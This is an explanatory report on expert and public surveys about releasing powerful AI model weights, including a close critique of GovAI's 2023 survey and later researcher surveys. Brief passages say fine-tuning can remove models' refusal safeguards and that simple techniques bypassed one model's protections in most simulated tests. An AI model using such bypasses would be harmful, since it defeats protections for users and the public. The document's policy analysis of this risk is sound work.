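# Surveys of AI experts, lab staff and the public on releasing powerful model weights

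## What releasing model weights means and how opinion on it is measured

Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model gives useful output. Anyone with a copy of the weights, code to run them and enough computing power can use the model without the developer's help, and can train it further for purposes the developer never intended. Most leading AI companies keep the weights of their best models private and sell access over the internet. Others publish their weights for anyone to download. Models released this way are called "open-weight".

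Whether developers should release the weights of highly capable models is a long-running dispute in AI policy. Researchers have put versions of this question to AI company staff, governance experts, machine learning researchers and the public. The meaning of the answers depends considerably on how respondents understood "release" and "powerful", which have no fixed definitions.

### Forms of release

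The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a large review of the scientific evidence on AI risks, lists seven levels of access to a model. At the lowest, outsiders cannot use the model at all. With hosted access, the developer keeps the weights, and people use the model through an application or an API (a connection that lets other programs send it requests). Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it a little further on their own examples, without giving them the weights. At higher levels, developers release the weights, and at the most open levels they also release the training data and code.

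The step from hosting a model to letting people download it matters most in the dispute over releasing weights. A developer that hosts its model can filter requests, close an abuser's account, fix a fault for all users at once or switch the model off. It can't do any of this to a copy on someone else's machine.

A hosted model can later become open-weight. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI unveiled its Kimi K3 model on July 17, 2026 through its own service, and three days later stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that the company planned to publish the full weights by July 27 so that other organisations could host and modify K3 themselves. The weights later came out.

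People often call such models "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains a formal definition of open-source AI, requires developers to release the code used to make the model and information about its training data along with the weights. The data itself can stay private, but the information must be detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system", as quoted in BigDATAwire (2024). Few prominent models meet this standard. Mozilla, which campaigns for openness, reports in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that none of the sixteen notable open releases it covers includes the data recipe. There are exceptions outside that group, such as a national model from a Swiss public consortium that published the weights, data and training code together. It is therefore unclear whether people answering a survey question about "open source AI" have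 in mind the strict definition or any downloadable model.

In a staged release, the developer gives the model to a small group first and to larger groups later, and may or may not publish the weights at the end. Anthropic kept the weights of its Claude Mythos Preview private and gave access to trusted cyber defenders, because the model could build sophisticated attacks on software by itself. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic publication, reports that those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The Chinese company Z.ai first had vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then offered wider access through an API, and finally published the full weights.

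Two accounts of that release differ considerably. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, present it as a practical example of careful staging. Z.ai co-wrote the framework with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation. Fasano and colleagues, who work for a competitor, describe a model released without meaningful safeguards, and report that simple techniques got past its protections between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. Both accounts come from interested parties, but they are compatible, because staging allows time for testing and preparation but does little to change what people can do with the weights once they have them.

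### The arguments on each side

The basic worry about open release is that nobody can undo it. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, but a motivated person can still get a copy that someone else stored or reposted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats such removal as a real barrier to casual misuse. If someone discovers a dangerous ability after release, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make people switch to it.

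The other worry is that people can remove a model's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and further training can undo this. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful examples was enough, and other work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke techniques for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge. Running and modifying the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so at the frontier this concern is mostly about well-resourced actors. But a single capable team can remove the safeguards and repost the modified model for everyone else.

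Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems to be more robust than adding defences afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as ten times more effective against harmful fine-tuning, though it may also reduce useful abilities. It does not help much when a user supplies the missing information while using the model.

Supporters of open weights argue that they allow things that hosted access does not, or allows only at the developer's discretion. Some research on how models work inside requires the weights themselves. With the weights, outside researchers can also check a company's claims about its model without asking permission, and look for flaws that the company missed or chose not to disclose. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so without open weights, universities, small firms and most countries would in practice have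 to rent models from a handful of companies. A hospital or law firm can run an open-weight model on its own machines and keep its records there. Small models can also run offline, and Mozilla gives the example of East African farmers who get a diagnosis by pointing a phone at a cassava leaf.

Security is an argument both for and against releasing weights. Defenders can adapt an open-weight model and run it on their own systems, a benefit that Fasano and colleagues concede even while criticising GLM-5.3. Hosted models also have security weaknesses. Customers with fine-tuning access can sometimes override the safeguards, and thieves could steal private weights, although no thefts had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025.

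Much of the argument is about what researchers call marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already make possible. If a criminal can get the same help elsewhere, publishing one more set of weights adds little risk. But this reasoning can justify every release in a long series while the total risk climbs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises that problem. Its overall judgement is that for models not capable enough to be dangerous, the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk the decision-makers will accept. Tse and colleagues cite this judgement without the condition about dangerous capability, although most of the disagreement about the strongest models is over that condition.

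### How capable open-weight models are in late 2026

The best open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a common capability index. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and a closed model had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows each day until the next open release; Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out. The measure excludes any stronger models that companies have not made public.

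Other measures show a wider gap. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in early 2026 on its own index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months, but caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests. They also describe a trial on realistic office and research tasks, in which open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of roughly four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. So open-weight models may look somewhat closer to the frontier on public tests than they are in practice.

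A model some months behind the leading ones can still be very capable. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 the security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model, working by itself with about $1,000 of computing, turned them into attacks that could read files and steal saved passwords from anyone who merely loaded a web page.

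Someone who gave an opinion in 2023 on releasing "powerful" models may have been picturing something far weaker than what anyone can download today. GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, scores about 126 on Epoch AI's index, while Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores about 152. For comparison, GPT-5.5 scores around 8 points higher than GPT-5.

### Four questions that often run together

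"Should powerful AI models be open?" sounds like one question. It contains at least four:

1. Should the weights of this particular model come out?
2. Should developers hold back some models by choice?
3. Should a review of possible harms come before release?
4. Should the law require any of this?

People can answer these questions separately, and institutions do. Tse and colleagues would decide each release case by case, publishing the weights if the risk is broadly acceptable, restricting or staging access if it is tolerable only with precautions, and suspending release if the model crosses a red line. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview by its own choice. Z.ai had outsiders test GLM-5.3 and still published it, so a model can be both reviewed and openly released.

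In a 2024 report, the NTIA, a US government agency, weighed restricting, monitoring and promoting open weights. It accepted that open weights may carry risks but recommended against legal restrictions "at this time", and in favour of gathering evidence and keeping the capacity to act. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in 2026 and decided against it.

A hypothetical survey respondent, a software engineer at a hospital, runs an open-weight model on the hospital's own servers so that patient records never leave the building. She is glad the developer published it. She also thinks a company whose new model can break into browsers should keep the weights back for a while, and that independent testers should examine any such model before it is released. But she opposes a law requiring this review, because she expects large companies to absorb the cost and university labs to give up.

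Someone can consistently support open AI models and safety testing by companies while opposing legislation. If a pollster asks her whether AI models should be open to everyone, she may well think of their use in a hospital and say yes. If another asks whether companies should test powerful models for safety before releasing them, she will also say yes. One headline would then count her as a supporter of openness and the other as a supporter of caution. If a third pollster asks only about legislation, her "no" could be mistaken for indifference to safety. Conversely, a company employee might reject voluntary restraint because a company that holds back alone loses customers, and want a law for the same reason. The exact wording of each question can also affect the answers.

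### Basic survey terms

A survey can represent only the people it could have reached. Researchers choose whom to invite from a list called the sampling frame, such as people who published at certain conferences or the staff of certain companies. There is no complete register of AI experts, so in surveys such as the 2023 one of AI lab staff and governance experts, the choice of frame largely determines who counts as an expert.

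The response rate is the share of invited people who answer. Suppose researchers invite 1,000 people, 200 reply, and 160 of those agree with a statement, so the reported figure is 80%. If none of the 800 people who didn't reply would have agreed, the true share in the whole group is 16%; if all of them would have, it is 96%. Opinion among people who don't reply is rarely that one-sided, but researchers can't tell from the number of replies alone where in that range the true share falls. Nonresponse bias is the error that arises when people who answer differ in opinion from people who don't. It is a particular worry if people with strong feelings about AI risk are more likely to reply.

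Polls of the general public often use an opt-in panel, a pool of people who have signed up to take online surveys. Pollsters then weight the answers, counting some people more and others less, so that the sample resembles the population in traits such as age and education. Weighting can correct for having too few older people, but it helps much less if people who join online panels feel differently about technology from people who don't.

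Most opinion questions on release use an agreement scale, an ordered set of answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Researchers often score the answers as numbers, say from −2 to 2, and report the average. An average near zero could mean that everyone is close to neutral, or that half the respondents strongly agree and half strongly disagree, so the full spread of answers is more informative than the average alone.

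## The 2023 survey of AI lab staff and governance experts

In April 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), an AI policy research organisation, began surveying experts on what the companies building the most advanced AI should do to reduce risk. One of the survey's 50 statements was that these companies should not open-source powerful models unless they can show that doing so is safe enough. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports that 43 of the 51 people who responded to this statement agreed, seven disagreed and one was neutral.

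The sample was small, and the researchers hand-picked people with a record in AI safety and governance. Their answers are therefore better evidence of what people in that field thought in early 2023 than of what AI experts as a whole thought.

### Who took part

The survey ran from April 26 to May 8, 2023. Schuett and colleagues invited 92 people, and 51 responded. They describe this response rate of 55.4% as high for a survey of AI experts.

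The researchers chose the 92 experts in four steps. They started with sectors: AI labs, academia, civil society (think tanks and nonprofits), and a mixed group of government, consulting firms and other technology companies. They then picked organisations within each sector, picked individuals within each organisation, and added some experts from outside those organisations. They judged expertise from signs such as publications and role, and also considered who was likely to be available and willing. Statisticians call this a purposive sample, because the researchers choose people for what they know instead of drawing names at random.

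The 51 respondents could select more than one sector, and they made 57 selections in total. Twenty-five said they worked at an AI lab, 13 in academia and 13 in civil society, and none selected government. The paper gives the lab share as 43.9%, which is 25 of the 57 selections, but lab staff made up 49% of the respondents.

Thirty-three respondents agreed to be named. Eleven of them listed Google DeepMind as their affiliation and one listed Anthropic, but none listed OpenAI, Microsoft or Meta. About half of the lab group is therefore anonymous, and outsiders can't tell whether anyone from Meta answered. That is particularly unfortunate for this question because *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) describes Meta as an especially vocal supporter of open release.

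The people named from outside the labs include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the philosopher Toby Ord, Jason Matheny of the think tank RAND, and two staff members of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. At least one, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, worked for a company whose business depends on open models. Another, Robert Trager, worked at GovAI itself.

On May 5, while the survey was still open, the authors held a one-hour online workshop for the same 92 people on creating best practices for AI labs. They reminded the 21 who attended to fill in the survey, so some respondents may have answered just after discussing the subject with the authors. The authors collected names and answers on separate forms, which should have reduced any pressure to please them.

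### What the statement said

All the statements concerned "AGI labs". The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that reaches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. An AGI lab was any organisation with the stated goal of building AGI, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. The survey also counted Microsoft and Meta because they do similar research.

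Schuett and colleagues drew the 50 statements from labs' existing practices and stated plans, proposals in the literature, and conversations with experts and colleagues. Respondents had to answer 30 of them, including the one on open-sourcing, and could skip the other 20. They rated each statement on an agreement scale from −2 to 2 or chose "I don't know", which the averages exclude. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, or about 13 seconds per statement for someone who answered all 50.

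The statement on open release reads "AGI labs should not open-source powerful models ...". Its title in the paper's full list of statements is "No open-sourcing", but everywhere else the authors call it "no unsafe open-sourcing" "to avoid misconceptions". The second title is fairer, since the exception makes a large difference to what people were agreeing to, but anyone citing the result would do better to quote the full sentence.

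The survey opened by defining AGI, AGI labs, and safety and governance practices, but it did not define "open-source" or "powerful". Later in 2023, five of the survey's seven authors co-wrote the paper by Seger and colleagues, which defines an open-source model as one whose trained weights and architecture (the code that specifies the model's structure) are both public, whatever the licence allows. It defines a "highly capable" model as one that performs well across a broad range of cognitive tasks, often as well as a person or better. Many of the survey's respondents in April probably had something similar in mind, because people in the field already used "open-source" loosely.

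Respondents also had few examples of powerful open models to consider. Meta had offered the weights of its LLaMA model to selected researchers earlier that year, and someone leaked them to the public within about a week. Meta openly released the next version, Llama 2, in July, two months after the survey closed. OpenAI offered GPT-4 only as a hosted service.

The survey's examples of AGI labs have dated too. In 2026 Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, described two Chinese models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, as the most powerful open-weight models yet. The survey's five examples included neither company. They did include Microsoft, which in July 2026 signed an open letter with 34 other companies warning Washington not to over-restrict open source, according to Tech Policy Press. The signatories argue that the test of American leadership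 in AI will be whether the country builds a strong, open ecosystem (Microsoft, 2026). Someone could sign that letter and still agree with the 2023 statement, which makes an exception for models that a company has shown to be safe. Respondents also answered for themselves, not for their employers.

### How the experts answered

Of the 51 respondents, 29 strongly agreed and 14 somewhat agreed. One neither agreed nor disagreed, six somewhat disagreed and one strongly disagreed. Nobody chose "I don't know". In total, 84.3% agreed and 13.7% disagreed. The mean score was 1.25, a little above "somewhat agree", and the median answer was "strongly agree".

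That level of agreement was typical of the survey, in which 85.2% of respondents agreed with the average statement, but the level of disagreement was three times the average of 4.6%. Only two statements had a higher percentage of disagreement: that labs should not deploy models much more capable than any that exist (16.2%), and that they should let researchers from rival labs scrutinise powerful models before deployment (15.4%). Both were optional, so fewer people answered them, and no statement in the survey had more than seven opponents. Only one person was neutral or unsure about open-sourcing, compared with about one in ten respondents on the average statement, so most of those who did not support the open-sourcing statement opposed it.

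The statement ranked 37th of the 50 by mean score, but 20th by the share of people who strongly agreed. The rankings differ because a sizeable minority opposed the statement, which pulled down the mean despite strong support from most respondents. The exact position matters little, because if two of the people who somewhat disagreed had somewhat agreed instead, the mean would have been 1.33 and the statement would have tied for 32nd.

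The table gives the number of people who chose each answer, for this statement and six related ones that were also compulsory.

| Statement (shortened) | Strongly agree | Somewhat agree | Neither | Somewhat disagree | Strongly disagree | Don't know | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | 47 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.90 |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | 44 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.88 |
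| Commission outside audits before deployment | 43 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.80 |
| Review research internally before publishing it | 38 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.69 |
| Deploy powerful models in stages | 25 | 22 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Don't open-source powerful models unless shown to be safe enough | 29 | 14 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Strongly consider deploying powerful models only through an API | 23 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.19 |

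The first four rows cover checks for harm. A lab can carry out all of these checks and still publish the weights, much as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. The near-unanimous support for audits and risk assessments therefore shows little about whether these experts wanted labs to keep weights private.

The last three rows are about how a model reaches its users, and all three had weaker support. Fewer people strongly agreed with staged deployment than with the statement on open-sourcing, but only two opposed it, so its mean was slightly higher. The statement that labs should "strongly consider" deploying powerful models only through an API had the lowest mean of the seven, even though its wording was the mildest. Schuett and colleagues think it might have scored even lower with a plain "should".

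The answers to another statement make the seven dissenters' position harder to understand. Fifty of the 51 respondents agreed that labs should put appropriate safety restrictions on powerful models after deployment, such as limits on who can use a model and how. The other respondent was neutral. So at least six of the seven people who disagreed about open-sourcing wanted such restrictions, which a developer can't enforce once people have downloaded the weights. Similarly, 38 people answered an optional statement on checking customers' identities before letting them use powerful models, and none disagreed.

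The authors did not ask people to explain their answers, so it is impossible to tell why the dissenters disagreed. They may have been thinking of hosted products when they read those statements, or thought that licence terms would be enough of a restriction. Some may even have disagreed about open-sourcing because they wanted a ban with no exception.

### Lab staff, academics and civil society

The three main groups gave very similar answers on open-sourcing. The mean was 1.24 among 25 lab staff, 1.36 among 11 academics and 1.27 among 11 people in civil society. (The paper's text gives 13 for each of the smaller groups, perhaps because some people ticked two sectors.) The groups are so small that if one academic had strongly disagreed instead of strongly agreeing, the academics' mean would have fallen from the highest of the three to the lowest, at 1.00.

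Schuett and colleagues used a chi-squared test to compare the groups on each statement. The test compares the number of people in each group who gave each kind of answer with the number expected if the groups did not differ. They found no significant difference between sectors, or between men and women, on any of the 50 statements, although the men's mean on open-sourcing was somewhat higher than the women's (1.38 against 1.07).

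The test had little chance of detecting a difference on this statement. Only seven people in the whole sample disagreed, so the expected number among the 11 academics was one or two, and chi-squared results are unreliable when expected numbers are that small. The authors also adjusted for running many tests, which reduces false positives but makes real differences harder to detect. They acknowledge that tests on such small groups may lack sensitivity. The survey detected no difference between lab staff and academics on open release, but this doesn't show that they held the same view.

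Across all the statements together, lab staff did agree significantly more than either of the other groups, with a mean of 1.54 compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics. In *New Survey*, a summary on GovAI's website, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues say that the experts closest to the technology appear to show the highest average agreement.

The analysis compared the groups with a Mann-Whitney U test, which takes every possible pair of ratings, one from each group, and counts how often the first group's rating is higher. It pooled all the ratings, so one person's answers to 50 statements count as though up to 50 people had given them. This makes a difference between the groups look more certain than it is.

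The published figures are also inconsistent. The paper's appendix gives each group's mean score on every statement, and the average of those 50 means is about 1.4 for both lab staff and academics, so it doesn't show the reported gap. The reported test statistic for labs against civil society is 1,106,715, but groups of 25 and 13 people who each rate 50 statements can produce at most 812,500 pairs. It is unclear what, if anything, went wrong. The authors published the answers but withheld respondents' sectors to protect their anonymity, so outsiders can't redo the comparison.

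The overall gap does not appear in responses to the statement on open release. Lab staff were, if anything, slightly less supportive of that statement than academics and civil society respondents combined, whose mean was 1.32.

### What the authors concluded

Schuett and colleagues mainly concluded that experts broadly agree on what AGI labs should do. A majority agreed with 49 of the 50 statements; the exception was that labs should notify other labs before deploying powerful models. The authors hoped that labs would compare their own practices with the list, and that regulators and standards bodies would draw on it.

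The paper says little about open-sourcing and doesn't mention it in the abstract or the list of key findings. It briefly discusses open-sourcing alongside staged deployment and API access. On average, respondents "only somewhat agreed" with the statements about these practices. The authors suspect that the statements were too general, because the right way to deploy a model may depend on the circumstances.

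This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation. The statement on assessing risks before deployment was just as general, and 47 people strongly agreed with it. Elsewhere the authors suggest abstract wording raised agreement across the survey, so they use the same feature to explain both the high scores and the lower ones. General wording probably raises agreement when people can't think of a case where the advice would be wrong. Such cases come to mind more easily with open release, for example when outside researchers need a model's weights to study how it works.

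Seger and colleagues give a fuller version of the position in their paper. They argue that some highly capable models will be too risky to open-source, at least at first, but may become safe to release as society's defences improve. They say that before publishing weights, a developer should examine how someone might fine-tune the model for harmful purposes and let its testers try to do so. They also want governments to enforce safety measures when the stakes are high enough. They do not claim that any model of 2023 was already too dangerous to release. Someone could agree with the survey's statement and reject most of this, particularly government enforcement, since the statement covers only what labs should do.

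### Limits the authors named

The authors accept that their sample probably missed some leading experts, that it was likely biased towards people they knew, and that those who responded may have differed from those who didn't. They say the list leaned strongly towards people with a record in AGI safety and governance. For future surveys, they suggest adding people from other fields, such as safety engineers and specialists from the aviation and nuclear industries, as well as more junior researchers. They do not mention open-source developers, who have the most obvious stake in this statement.

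The statements had no time frame. The authors write that some respondents may have taken them to be about the present, and others about the next few years or the period just before AGI. This could matter a good deal for open release. Two people might both think that developers could safely publish any model that existed in 2023 but should keep the weights of a near-human system private. If one took "powerful models" to mean the best models of the day and the other took it to mean future systems, the first would disagree with the statement and the second would agree, so the survey would record opposing answers from people with the same view.

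The only open-ended question asked respondents which practices were missing from the list. Their suggestions differed on openness. One was that labs should allow for degrees of openness between fully closed and fully open, and use responsible AI licences, which forbid certain uses of a model. Seger and colleagues doubt that such licences are effective once anyone can download a model, because breaches are hard to track. Another suggestion was that labs should give even API access only to applications they have vetted.

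### Outside evaluations

The Unjournal, which arranges public evaluations of research, published two evaluations of the paper in 2025. The Unjournal (2025) disclosed a minor conflict of interest in the second evaluation. david_reinstein and Pacchiardi (2025), who managed the process, report in *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* that both evaluators rated the paper highly and considered it useful for policy. They also quote criticisms of the survey as a whole, some of which apply to the statement on open-sourcing.

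The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025) lists the over-representation of people already worried about safety among the paper's key limitations. This is a serious problem for the 84% figure, since people who work on the risks of advanced AI are more likely than most to have thought about what could go wrong with an open release. A sample with more open-source developers might have given a quite different answer.

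The second evaluator pointed out that some of the survey's statements came from what labs already did or planned to do, so it is not surprising that lab staff agreed with them. This could also be true of the statement on open release. By 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic were offering their leading models only as hosted services, so any of their staff who agreed with the statement were endorsing something close to their employer's existing policy. But lab staff did not support the statement more than other respondents did, so this can't account for much of the support.

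The first evaluator also thought that the statements mostly captured agreement in principle, because they did not mention the downsides of each practice. The evaluator asked whether respondents would still support outside audits if these significantly delayed product releases. For open-sourcing, one could ask whether they would still want labs to hold back weights if this left a few companies in control of the best models, or kept independent researchers from studying them. Schuett and colleagues did not ask about such downsides. Their respondents may well have had them in mind, and the seven who disagreed may have thought them too great. In a comment on the evaluations, david_reinstein called for a similar survey that takes the choice of respondents and the design of the questions more seriously.

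## What machine learning researchers say about sharing models and reviewing research before publication

GovAI's 2023 survey drew mainly on people with a record in AI safety and governance. Answers were more mixed in surveys that invited people because they publish AI research, whether or not they work on its risks. In 2019, most machine learning researchers surveyed supported discussing the ethics of risky work before publishing it, but only 22% thought researchers must always share trained models. In 2022, 59% of the natural language processing researchers surveyed thought it was unethical to release a system that people can easily misuse. But in 2024, most respondents to a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers wanted advanced models to be open-source.

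Only the 2024 question was about advanced models, and it did not mention safety, review or exceptions. So none of these results directly shows what researchers think about publishing the weights of the most capable models of 2026.

### The 2019 survey of conference authors

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of machine learning researchers conducted between September 16 and October 13, 2019. Several of its authors worked at GovAI, then part of Oxford University. The team emailed 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the field's two leading conferences, and 524 of them (17%) completed at least part of the survey. Some had papers accepted in 2018, while others had published in 2015 and had already answered a similar survey in 2016.

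Zhang and colleagues looked up public information on the respondents and on a random sample of 446 people who didn't respond. Respondents were more likely to work in academia (80% against 68%) and to be PhD students (33% against 20%), and they had fewer citations. Similar shares of the two groups worked in industry, and about nine in ten people in each were men. Zhang and colleagues saw no worrying bias in this, although they couldn't tell from the comparison whether the two groups held different opinions. They also note that a sample of conference authors may underrepresent industry researchers who work on products.

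Respondents answered the survey during what was probably the field's best-known argument about withholding a model. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that generates text, but published only a small version because of concerns about malicious use. It released the full model in November, a few weeks after the survey closed.

### Support for review before publication

The survey defined "pre-publication review" as an institution having a strong norm or policy of discussing the ethics of publishing work that has some chance of harmful effects. The lead and senior authors would take part, the discussion would last at least an hour, and it could lead to real decisions, such as leaving out part of the research. Taking into account downsides such as the time it would take researchers, respondents said how far they agreed that "machine learning research institutions (including firms,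 governments, and universities)" should do this.

Of the 373 people who answered, 76 strongly agreed and 147 somewhat agreed, while 72 somewhat disagreed and 54 strongly disagreed. The other 24 didn't know. The paper reports 59% support because it adds two rounded percentages, but the counts give just under 60%. Excluding those who didn't know, support was 64%. The scale had no neutral option, so some of the 219 people who "somewhat" agreed or disagreed may not have had much of an opinion.

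This is a clear majority, but about a third of respondents were opposed. By contrast, 50 of the 51 experts in the 2023 survey agreed that labs should review research internally before publishing it. Part of the difference may come from the questions, since the 2019 question described a specific procedure and mentioned a drawback, while the 2023 question did neither. The choice of respondents probably matters too. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers who were more familiar with AI safety, or who wanted the field to prioritize it more, were significantly more likely to support review, and GovAI picked its 2023 experts largely for their work on such subjects.

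The review these researchers endorsed is also fairly light. Colleagues discuss the work among themselves, with no outside assessor or required tests, and the authors could then publish everything. A researcher who supports that might still object to a company or government agency deciding whether a model is safe enough to release.

Conferences moved towards more review after the survey. In 2020 NeurIPS required authors to submit statements on the impact of their work for the first time, and it rejected four papers on ethical grounds after ethics advisers examined them. More recent conference papers can include a checklist that covers models directly. The checklist in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) requires authors to state whether they describe safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, such as pre-trained language models. Its guidelines suggest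 conditions of use, restricted access or safety filters, but note that effective safeguards are difficult and ask authors only to make their best effort. The authors answered that the question didn't apply to their paper.

### Which parts of research to share

Zhang and colleagues also asked how openly researchers should share seven parts of their work, from a general description of the methods to the trained model itself. Each respondent rated three of the seven, chosen at random, on a six-point scale from 0 ("it doesn't matter") to 5 ("it must be shared every time").

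The table gives the percentage who chose each of the three most open answers. The paper reports only the mean for algorithms.

| Part of the research | Respondents | Must share every time | Need a very strong reason not to share | Encouraged to share | Mean (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level description of methods | 172 | 84% | 11% | 4% | 4.81 |
| Results | 174 | 74% | 19% | 5% | 4.63 |
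| Detailed description of methods | 161 | 66% | 21% | 9% | 4.52 |
| Algorithms | 153 | not given | not given | not given | 4.30 |
| Code | 143 | 27% | 31% | 34% | 3.74 |
| Training data | 173 | 16% | 40% | 29% | 3.54 |
| Trained model | 143 | 22% | 31% | 27% | 3.46 |

Far more respondents supported compulsory sharing for descriptions of research than for its working parts. Two thirds thought that researchers must always share a detailed account of their methods, but barely a quarter thought the same about code.

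The pattern is much less clear among the working parts. If support fell steadily as things became easier to use directly, the trained model would come last, because someone can run it as it is. It has the lowest mean, but the gap between it and training data is small and could be due to chance. Training data comes last on the strictest answer, at 16%, even though turning a dataset into a model takes expertise and computing power. (The paper's text presents the 22% for trained models as the low end.)

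So ease of use, and therefore ease of misuse, can't be the whole explanation. Datasets may contain private or copyrighted material. Tidying code for other people to use takes time, and a company may want to keep a model it paid to train. Many papers have also been published without code, but it is hard to see what a paper would contain without any methods or results. The survey didn't include a question about people's reasons.

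Some evidence suggests that safety concerns were not the main reason. Familiarity with AI safety predicted support for pre-publication review, but neither familiarity nor wanting AI safety to have a higher priority significantly predicted how openly people thought researchers should share their work. This is a crude test, however, because the authors averaged each person's answers across whichever three parts they saw. If safety-minded researchers were wary only of sharing trained models, the average could easily hide it.

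Over half of respondents thought either that researchers must always share trained models or that they need a very strong reason not to, and 80% chose one of the three most open answers. Most of the rest chose a mild preference for sharing or left it up to the researchers. The 22% figure therefore doesn't mean that the other 78% wanted researchers to keep trained models private.

Respondents could not say that researchers should withhold a model, because none of the six answers was against sharing. Someone who thought GPT-2 was too dangerous to publish had to choose something like "researchers need a very strong reason not to share", which was also the natural choice for a supporter of openness who accepted rare exceptions. The answers therefore show how strong a duty to share respondents think researchers have, but give little evidence about whether they think researchers sometimes have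 a duty to withhold.

The paper reports no significant differences between academia and industry on sharing. Academics had a higher mean than people in industry on sharing trained models (3.54 against 3.05), but only 42 people from industry saw this item and some respondents belonged to both groups. Answers on trained models differed more by where respondents took their first degree. Those who studied in Asia had a mean of 4.04, compared with 3.29 for Europe and 3.16 for North America, with 34 to 45 people in each group. This gap is too large to dismiss easily as chance, but it would be worth checking in a bigger sample before anyone tries to explain it.

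### Whether releasing an easily misused system is unethical

In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked a more direct question about harm. They surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, in May and June 2022, about half a year before OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

The survey team wanted to reach people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. They recruited openly rather than from a fixed list, advertising through a professional association's mailing list, on Twitter, in Slack channels and at a conference, and writing personally to some senior researchers. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 met the publication requirement, and the results cover only them. Those 327 were about 5% of all the people who qualified. Nearly three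 quarters worked in academia and 58% were in the United States, and the team suspects that Twitter users were overrepresented.

Most respondents (59%) agreed or weakly agreed that it is unethical to build and publicly release a system that "can easily be used in harmful ways". Women were more likely to agree than men (74% against 53%). Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree, and the instructions told them to pick a side even if they had only a slight preference. The percentages exclude people who declined to pick one, for example by calling the question ill-posed.

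Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to predict how many of their peers would agree with each statement. The average prediction for this one was 57%, almost exactly right. Predictions on other subjects were much less accurate. For instance, respondents predicted that 47% would agree that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in NLP, but only 17% did. The accuracy on misuse may be partly luck, though. Respondents chose from bands 20 points wide, and Michael and colleagues point out that people who are unsure tend to guess near the middle. Such guesses will look accurate whenever the true figure is near 50%.

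The authors call the statement "admittedly vague" and say that the answer depends on how easily someone can misuse the system and how the developer releases it. They wanted to know whether researchers felt responsible for what others do with their work, and the statement measures that better than it measures opinion on open weights. A chatbot that anyone can use through a website is a publicly released system, so a respondent could agree with the statement while thinking only of hosted products. The statement also covers both building and releasing a system, and some people may object only to the release.

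That 41% disagreed is perhaps surprising, since the statement was about a system assumed to be easy to misuse. Some may have thought that the blame belongs to whoever misuses it. Others may have read the statement literally and noticed that agreeing would mean condemning much of their own field, because a program that writes fluent text can also write spam. The field's main association has adopted a milder professional code, under which computing professionals are asked only to consider whether people will use their work in socially responsible ways.

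Only 41% of respondents agreed that governments should regulate the development and deployment of NLP systems, even though the authors meant the statement to cover anyone who wanted any regulation at all. Some of the 59% who thought it wrong to release an easily misused system must therefore not have agreed with government regulation. Citing the 59% as support for restricting releases by law goes well beyond what respondents agreed to.

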